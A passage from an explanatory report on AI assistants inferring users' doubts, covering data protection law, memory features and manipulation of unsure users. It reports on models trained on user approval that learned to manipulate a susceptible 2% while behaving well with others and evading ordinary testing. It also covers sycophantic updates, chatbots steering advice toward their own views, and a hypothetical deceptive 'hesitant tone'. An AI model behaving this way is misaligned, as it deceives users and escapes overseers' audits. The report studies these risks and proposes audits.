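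Participants were uncomfortable with 22 inferences they rated as inaccurate and 15 they rated as accurate. In one inaccurate inference, the tool treated a detail from a job advert the user had pasted in as a fact about the user. In another, it mistook a single request for a lasting habit. Participants wanted to correct the inaccurate inferences, but for some of the accurate ones they cared more about who else could use them. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside apps used it to act for the user.

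People who agree to upload their chat history for a study probably worry less about privacy than most people. Still, the difference between recipients fits the tenant's case. She might be glad that her assistant knows she is unsure about moving, but angry if her letting agent found out before she had decided.

### Data protection law

Article 4 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, with no exception for information inferred by a computer. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that opinions and assessments about a person can be personal data. The note "Considering separation" in the tenant's account is therefore personal data, whether or not it is true.

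Some GDPR rights work less well for inferences than for other data. The right to take one's data to another company covers only data that the person provided, and the right to correct errors is hard to use when the dispute is about what someone privately believed in the past. Zaman and Garimella, citing two legal scholars, write that laws like the GDPR offer "virtually no protection" against inferred data, but this overstates the weakness of the GDPR's text.

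Article 9 gives extra protection to several kinds of data, including data that reveal political opinions or religious beliefs and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. A company generally needs explicit consent or another listed exception to process them. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that the article also covers data that reveal such things indirectly, and in 2023, in a case about Meta, that it applies whether or not the information is correct. Article 9 therefore probably covers a note that someone is losing her faith, doubts her diagnosis or may switch parties. It does not cover doubts about a marriage unless they reveal something on its list, though many people would find them just as sensitive.

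In the United States, the rules depend on the state. California's Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them to build a profile of someone's preferences, attitudes or psychological trends. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that people who ask for their data are entitled to see such inferences, including those the business generated itself. Colorado's privacy rules require consent for inferences about matters such as religion and health. Consent isn't needed for adults and teenagers if the purpose is obvious and the company doesn't share the inferences, uses them only for that purpose and deletes them within 24 hours. Neither state lists political opinions as sensitive data, so a user's doubt about a vote gets less protection there than in Europe.

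### The EU's ban on inferring emotions

The EU's AI Act has a stricter rule for workplaces and education. Article 5(1)(f), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, bans AI systems used there "to infer emotions of a natural person", except for medical or safety reasons. Whether this applies to detecting doubt depends on what the system analyses and on whether doubt counts as an emotion.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data and exclude those from written text. They do so because the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system mentions biometric data, although the article containing the ban doesn't. The Act defines biometric data as data from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. An employer's chatbot that searches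 typed messages for "I think" and "maybe" therefore falls outside the ban, but one that analyses pauses and rising pitch in speech might not. A chatbot that infers emotions from an employee's typing rhythm might also be banned, because the guidelines count keystroke patterns as biometric data, according to the law firm Freshfields.

The Act doesn't settle whether uncertainty is an emotion. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 18* gives the Act's examples, which include surprise, embarrassment and satisfaction but not doubt, though the words "such as" leave the list open. Recital 18 excludes physical states like fatigue, and the guidelines take a broad view of emotion that includes attitudes. Being 70% sure of a notice period looks more like a judgement than an emotion. The systems that detect hesitancy and ambivalence from people's voices come closer to detecting emotion, because ambivalence involves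 strong feelings for and against something. A developer would be wise to assume that the ban covers these systems.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the ban covers intentions, such as an employee's plan to resign. The Future of Privacy Forum reads it as excluding them, while Freshfields reports that the guidelines include them. The guidelines aren't binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, so courts may have to decide.

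The tutor ITSPOKE analyzed students' voices for signs of doubt to teach them better. If doubt counts as an emotion, a European school couldn't use such a tutor, because better teaching isn't one of the exceptions to the ban. The school could use one that looked for doubt only in typed answers. The setting also matters, since CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists emotion detection in an online language course among the uses outside the ban. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 44* gives as one reason for the ban that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and people's expressions of confidence vary in the same way.

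The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Elsewhere, recognising emotions from biometric data is legal but "high-risk", which brings extra duties. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*) and banned AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act's rule on manipulation isn't limited to biometric data, so it can apply to text.

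### What memory features let users see

Monteiro and colleagues distinguish between an assistant's memory, which holds facts from earlier messages, and the conclusions the assistant draws from those facts. ChatGPT's saved memories, for example, are short summaries of details from past conversations. The main assistants let users read and delete saved memories. In April 2025, OpenAI also let ChatGPT draw on past chats beyond the saved list, so the list no longer showed everything the assistant could use.

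If the list contains "Asked about ending a joint tenancy", the tenant can delete that line, but she can't see or delete what the model concludes about her marriage when it reads the line, because the conclusion may exist only while the model writes its reply. Deleting a stored conclusion may not help much if the model can draw it again from the old chat. The dashboard of a model's assumptions mentioned earlier addresses part of this problem, but it is a research project.

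Showing users where an inference came from would help them more. *GraphProfiler* links each inference to the posts behind it, and removing those posts lowered its success rate much more than removing the same number of posts at random. The method is designed as an attack, but a company could use it to show the tenant which two messages to delete.

### Comparing safeguards

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it costs or leaves open |
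|---|---|---|
| Asking instead of inferring | Conclusions the user doesn't know about | Takes her time, and the question may embarrass her or suggest a doubt she didn't have |
| Keeping estimates only for the session | Old doubts resurfacing, and leaks of a stored profile | The assistant can't learn her habits, and a saved chat allows the same inference later |
| Processing on her device | Access by the company, its advertisers or anyone who breaches its servers | Usually means a smaller model, and doesn't protect her from people who share the device |
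| Letting her see and correct the user model | Lasting mistakes | Takes effort, and puts her doubts on a screen where others may see them |
| Limiting what the company may use estimates for | Use by advertisers or a letting agent | She can't check that the company complies |

Letting users correct inferences matters most for doubts, because often only the user can say whether the inference is true. Gena recommends telling users what a system has inferred and why, and letting them contest it. But correction doesn't protect users when an accurate inference reaches someone who might misuse it. For that, they need limits on how the inference can be used, or no record of it at all.

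An assistant needs a long record to learn how a user expresses confidence, which conflicts with deleting everything after each session. It can avoid most of this conflict by storing the user's habits of expression without the topics discussed. For example, the note "hedges in most messages" is enough to stop the assistant from overreacting to a user's next "I think", and her husband would learn nothing about her doubts in particular if he snooped. He would learn a great deal from "hedged when asked about her marriage", which would hardly improve the assistant's estimate of her confidence.

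An assistant often doesn't need to infer a user's private beliefs or doubts to answer her question. If she asks whether one joint tenant can end a lease, the answer depends on the lease and local law, so the assistant can answer fully without forming a view of her marriage.

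## Manipulating users through their doubts

An estimate of what a user is unsure about also shows where she would be easiest to persuade. If a tenant uses a chatbot run by her letting agent, the estimate that helps the chatbot explain her lease can also show the agent that she is undecided about moving and worries most about the cost.

### Why doubts are valuable to a persuader

Unsure people are easier to sway, as Takayanagi and colleagues found in their share-price experiment. The reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose a tenant is deciding whether to move out, and an argument doubles the odds she gives to staying being the right choice. If she started at 45%, she ends up at 62% and probably stays, but if she started at 10%, she ends up at only 18% and still leaves.

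Knowing who is undecided therefore saves a persuader money. Suppose an agent has 1,000 tenants, of whom 700 will stay anyway, 200 have decided to leave and 100 are undecided. A sales call costs ten dollars and wins over 20% of the undecided tenants and 1% of those who have decided to leave. A rough detector correctly flags 80% of the undecided tenants and wrongly flags 20% of everyone else.

| Who gets a call | Calls | Tenants won over | Cost per tenant won over |
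|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 22 | $455 |
| Those the rough detector flags | 260 | 16 | $159 |
| Only the undecided | 100 | 20 | $50 |

Nearly seven in ten of the detector's flags are wrong, so it would be a poor guide for an assistant meant to help users. But it cuts the agent's cost per tenant by about two-thirds, because a false alarm wastes only a call. Estimates of doubt can therefore be useful for selling at a much lower accuracy than helping requires.

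### What counts as manipulation

An assistant manipulates a user when it changes her beliefs, her confidence or her choices in a way that depends on her not understanding what it is doing. This includes lies and true statements chosen to mislead her. By this definition, manipulation can be unintentional, and it doesn't have to leave the user worse off.

A hard case is an assistant that lowers an overconfident user's certainty without telling her. Suppose the tenant is 97% sure that her notice period is 60 days, but her record shows that she is right only about 75% of the time when she is this sure. The assistant could do any of these:

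- show her a clause that says 30 days
- ask her what might make 60 days wrong
- describe the lease in a hesitant tone, although it has no doubt about what the lease says

The clause would change her mind just as well if the assistant told her its aim. The question probably would too, since the people whom Ma and colleagues asked for opposing reasons knew what they were doing and still became better calibrated. So neither is manipulation, even if the assistant doesn't say why it chose them. But the hesitant tone is manipulation, even when it leaves her better calibrated and saves her a month's rent, because she would ignore it if she knew the assistant was faking it.

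The hesitant tone, which some people would defend as good for the tenant, helps her only if the assistant is right about her. If she is sure because she signed an amendment that the assistant hasn't seen, the false hesitation may talk her out of a correct answer, and she will have no way of finding out why. The assistant can also get the same result honestly, by telling her, "The last 20 times you were this sure, you were right 15 times."

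The definition is harder to apply to small choices of tone and order, because nobody can observe what a user would have done if she had understood them. A developer could get some idea by explaining these choices to half of a group of testers. If the effect disappears in that half, it depended on the testers not knowing about the choices.

### Shaping confidence to improve decisions

Takayanagi and colleagues propose something very like the hesitant tone, but for a good purpose. They call it self-confidence shaping: moving people's confidence to a chosen level so that they rely on an AI when they should. They took summaries of 20 companies' calls with financial analysts and wrote a positive, a neutral and a negative version of each, keeping the facts the same. People felt surer of their share-price predictions after reading a positive or negative version than after a neutral one. The strength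 of the tone correlated only weakly with people's confidence (0.22).

They also trained simple models to predict whether a person's confidence would be above or below the median, using the text and facts about the person. The best model was right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They propose using these predictions to identify when a financial expert will be too unsure of herself, then rewording the summary to make her surer.

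The estimated gains of nearly 50% come from how often people accepted the AI's prediction after disagreeing with it:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person confident | 27.9% | 20.9% |
| Person not confident | 41.2% | 43.2% |

The rise from 27.9% to 41.2% is a relative increase of 48%, and the fall from 43.2% to 20.9% is a relative decrease of 52%. Both figures describe how often people follow advice, so the share of correct decisions would change by much less. To achieve both gains, the system has to lower people's confidence when the AI is right and raise it when the AI is wrong, but a system that could tell when the AI was right could just give the right answer.

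Lowering everyone's confidence could do harm. If confident people behaved like the unconfident ones, they would accept about 13 more of every 100 correct AI predictions they disagreed with, but also 22 more of every 100 wrong ones. That helps only if the AI is right in at least 63% of disagreements. This assumes that people whose confidence a system has lowered would act like people who were unsure to begin with, which the experiment didn't test.

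Rewording a summary to make an expert surer is manipulation if she doesn't know about it, since she would presumably discount the cheerful tone if she knew why it was there. A broker who earns a fee on every trade could easily misuse the same predictor to find hesitant clients and the same rewording to get them to trade.

### Manipulation that nobody planned

The letting agent and the broker would be manipulating people on purpose, but a model can also learn to manipulate in training if developers reward it for replies that users like. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone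 else.

Ordinary testing could easily miss this manipulation. A random sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of including nobody from the susceptible 2%. On average it would include two, and their conversations would look like flukes. Using another language model to filter out bad replies helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

These were simulated users and 2024 models, but something milder has happened in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable, and said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have contributed. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) cites a large analysis of real conversations in which users sometimes rated replies higher when they handled a personal matter for the user, for example by scripting an emotional message word for word.

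Users don't always reward flattery, though. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had people discuss decisions with either an ordinary chatbot or one told to make them feel confident in their first inclination. People found the second chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Training on users' approval may therefore not lead to extreme flattery, but this does little to protect a susceptible minority, because their ratings hardly affect the average.

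A model's own opinions can also influence users. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models, on subjects from student debt to software design. When a user asked for an argument for one side, all six models wrote a strong one, regardless of the side. When a user asked for help deciding, the models tended to steer the advice toward their own view. For example, a programmer who leaned toward one of two designs could get a strong case for it by asking for one, but get a case for the other design after asking which to choose. People who ask for help deciding are usually unsure, so this steering affects the users who are easiest to persuade.

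### Whether conversation makes people surer

The clearest rise in confidence comes from experiments in which the AI was wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with a total of 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, that the model they used almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

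In one experiment, people answered "I don't know" 44% of the time without an AI and 3% of the time when they could consult one. In another, access to the AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 and cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%. When people earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, they consulted the AI a little less but still rarely admitted they didn't know. The effect was just as strong when the AI's answer appeared without their asking for it.

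The experiments show that an answer can remove doubt whether or not it is any good. Someone who wanted the tenant to stop wondering about her notice period might only need to give her a fluent reply. The experiments don't show that people are gullible in general, because participants could reasonably expect the AI to know more than they did.

An assistant can also raise a user's confidence by finding examples that fit what she already thinks. Suppose the tenant is 70% sure that most local leases require 60 days. If she is right, three in four leases require it, and if she is wrong, one in four does. Each 60-day lease picked at random would triple her odds, so three in a row would make her 98% sure. But if the assistant searched for leases with 60-day clauses, it would have found three either way, and she should still be 70% sure. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* tested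 this idea on 557 people who were trying to discover a rule behind some numbers. An ordinary chatbot made them surer of their guesses while making it harder for them to find the rule.

Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found that short political conversations with a flattering chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no effect on attitudes in that study, so the results mostly show what a chatbot can do when someone instructs it to flatter.

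Conlon and Schwardmann tested ordinary advice on 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Their 1,500 participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI for a few minutes or went straight to the decision. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's first inclination than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had chatted than if they hadn't. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected chatting to move them apart.

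People who chatted were also more confident that they had made the best decision. Some of this added confidence was justified on questions with a correct answer, because accuracy improved too (by 0.12 standard deviations), but matters of taste or morals had no correct answer to check it against. A person can therefore move away from her first inclination and still end up more confident than she was at the start.

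Conversation can also weaken a firmly held belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), about 2,200 people rated their belief in a conspiracy theory from 0 to 100, before and after discussing it with a language model. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted for at least two months.

People sometimes act differently without becoming surer. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026. Some were told the actual past inflation rate, some talked with an AI for up to five minutes about inflation and their own finances, some did both, and some did neither. Most people asked the AI about their household budgets, and it generally advised them to cut back. The conversation left their uncertainty about inflation and their understanding of economic concepts largely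 unchanged, but it changed how their expectations affected their planned and actual spending.

Gorodnichenko and Heil conclude that people may know what is coming without knowing what to do about it. A persuader can exploit their doubt about what to do. The letting agent's chatbot would only have to tell the tenant that the sensible response is to renew, without changing what she expects rents to do next year. An audit that measured only her beliefs about rents and her confidence in them would not detect this.

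### Whether tailored arguments persuade better

Tailoring an argument to the individual seems to make it only slightly more persuasive. The largest test is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), in which Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. Personalising the arguments added less than one percentage point to the change in people's attitudes. How developers trained and prompted the models mattered much more.

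A smaller study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), is less reassuring. In it, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent moved toward its position were 81% higher than in debates between two people. Without those facts, its advantage over a human debater was not statistically significant.

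Neither study gave the model a running estimate of what each person was unsure about. Both tested only whether personal information improves an argument, but an estimate of doubt is useful mainly for choosing whom to approach and when. The letting agent used the same sales pitch for every tenant and still saved most of its money by choosing the right ones to call. So weak results for tailored arguments are no reason to think that estimates of doubt are harmless.

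### Users who hand over the decision

Many users ask a chatbot to settle their doubts. Cheng and colleagues call this using a language model as an oracle. Someone who asks "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" wants a verdict, while someone who asks what to consider in judging whether the criticism was fair wants help reaching one. The researchers sorted messages this way using a language model, which they checked against human judges.

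In two public collections of chats, more than 90% of personal questions about what to believe asked for a verdict, for example on what a friend's text meant. Questions about what to do were more evenly split. The researchers also analysed about 141,000 messages donated by 52 regular users of ChatGPT or Claude. Among each person's subjective questions, the odds of asking for a verdict or a decision rose by about 40% a year. The larger public collection, which covers 2023 and 2024, showed no such rise, and these requests did not grow as a share of all the donors' messages.

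The donors were poor judges of their own habits. Their most common personal request was for a decision, but this ranked third in their own accounts, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent request. After seeing the analysis, 23 said they used AI more than they would like. One explained, "I doubt myself a LOT". Another tended to let the AI decide when they were stressed. If self-doubt leads people to ask for decisions, an assistant has the most influence over those who are least sure of themselves. But the sample was small, everyone in it had agreed to share their chats, and the study didn't measure whether they followed the advice.

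A chatbot's behaviour may also affect how often people ask it to judge or decide for them. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed a three-week trial with 1,015 people. Participants asked for verdicts and decisions in 5.4% of their messages to a flattering chatbot, 5.5% to a contrary one and 4.4% to a balanced one.

A user who hands over a decision may get an answer that depends on trivial details. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that models have strong, repeatable preferences even where no option is clearly best, and that seemingly unimportant changes to a question can radically shift them. If the tenant asks "Should I stay or go?", she may take the reply as a judgement about her life even if a different wording would have produced the opposite advice.

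### Legal and company rules

The first ban in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether distorting people's behaviour is the aim or just the effect, so a company can't escape it merely by saying it meant no harm.

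The requirement of significant harm excludes many cases. A chatbot that nudged the tenant into renewing a lease she could afford would probably be legal under this article, though consumer law might still apply. A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. This might protect a tenant who is deep in debt, but being undecided isn't on the list.

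The companies' rules are broader, because they apply even when no one is harmed. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, tells Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses. It adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong, which is close to the definition of manipulation above. The constitution also forbids businesses that build on Claude from turning it against their own users.

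OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, bars them from steering users toward the models' own agenda, including by emphasising some facts and leaving out others. A chatbot that noticed the tenant's worry about money and mentioned only the costs of moving would break this rule even if every figure was correct. But a model may not follow the rule, and an operator can build on a model from a company that has no such rule.

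### Disclosure, limits on use and audits

Telling users about a slant helps if they can correct for it. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute their result partly to people discounting the agreement they expect from a chatbot while keeping the information it gives. Consistent with this, choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly than among less frequent users. But users can discount only a slant they know about. The tenant wouldn't learn from a notice reading "This assistant estimates how sure you are" that the chatbot had stressed moving costs because she seemed worried about them. She would need to be told that at the time, along with who was paying for the advice.

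A ban on using estimates of doubt for selling or persuasion would deal with the problem more directly. But it is hard to decide what counts as persuasion when the letting agent's chatbot gives advice about staying. One workable rule would let the estimate affect how much the chatbot explains, but not which option it recommends or which considerations it leaves out.

Auditors can check from outside whether a chatbot follows this rule. *Advising or Convincing?* compares pairs of replies to measure how much a model's answer changes with the user's stated position and how much with the model's own. An auditor could adapt the method by sending a letting agent's chatbot the same question from a tenant who is sure she wants to leave, one who is sure she wants to stay and one who is undecided. The undecided tenant should get more explanation, so the auditor would ignore length and compare the recommendations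 and the reasons given for leaving and for staying.

An auditor has to ask the chatbot for advice. The six models in *Advising or Convincing?* argued either side equally well on request, so a test of that ability would have missed the steering. The auditor also has to word each question several ways, since a difference between sure and unsure users might otherwise come only from the phrasing. If the chatbot recommends renewing to 20% of sure tenants and 30% of unsure ones, the auditor needs about 290 replies for each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

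The auditor should also oversample the kinds of users most likely to be susceptible, such as people who are lonely or in debt. Otherwise the audit could pass a model like those of Williams and Carroll, which treated 98% of users properly.
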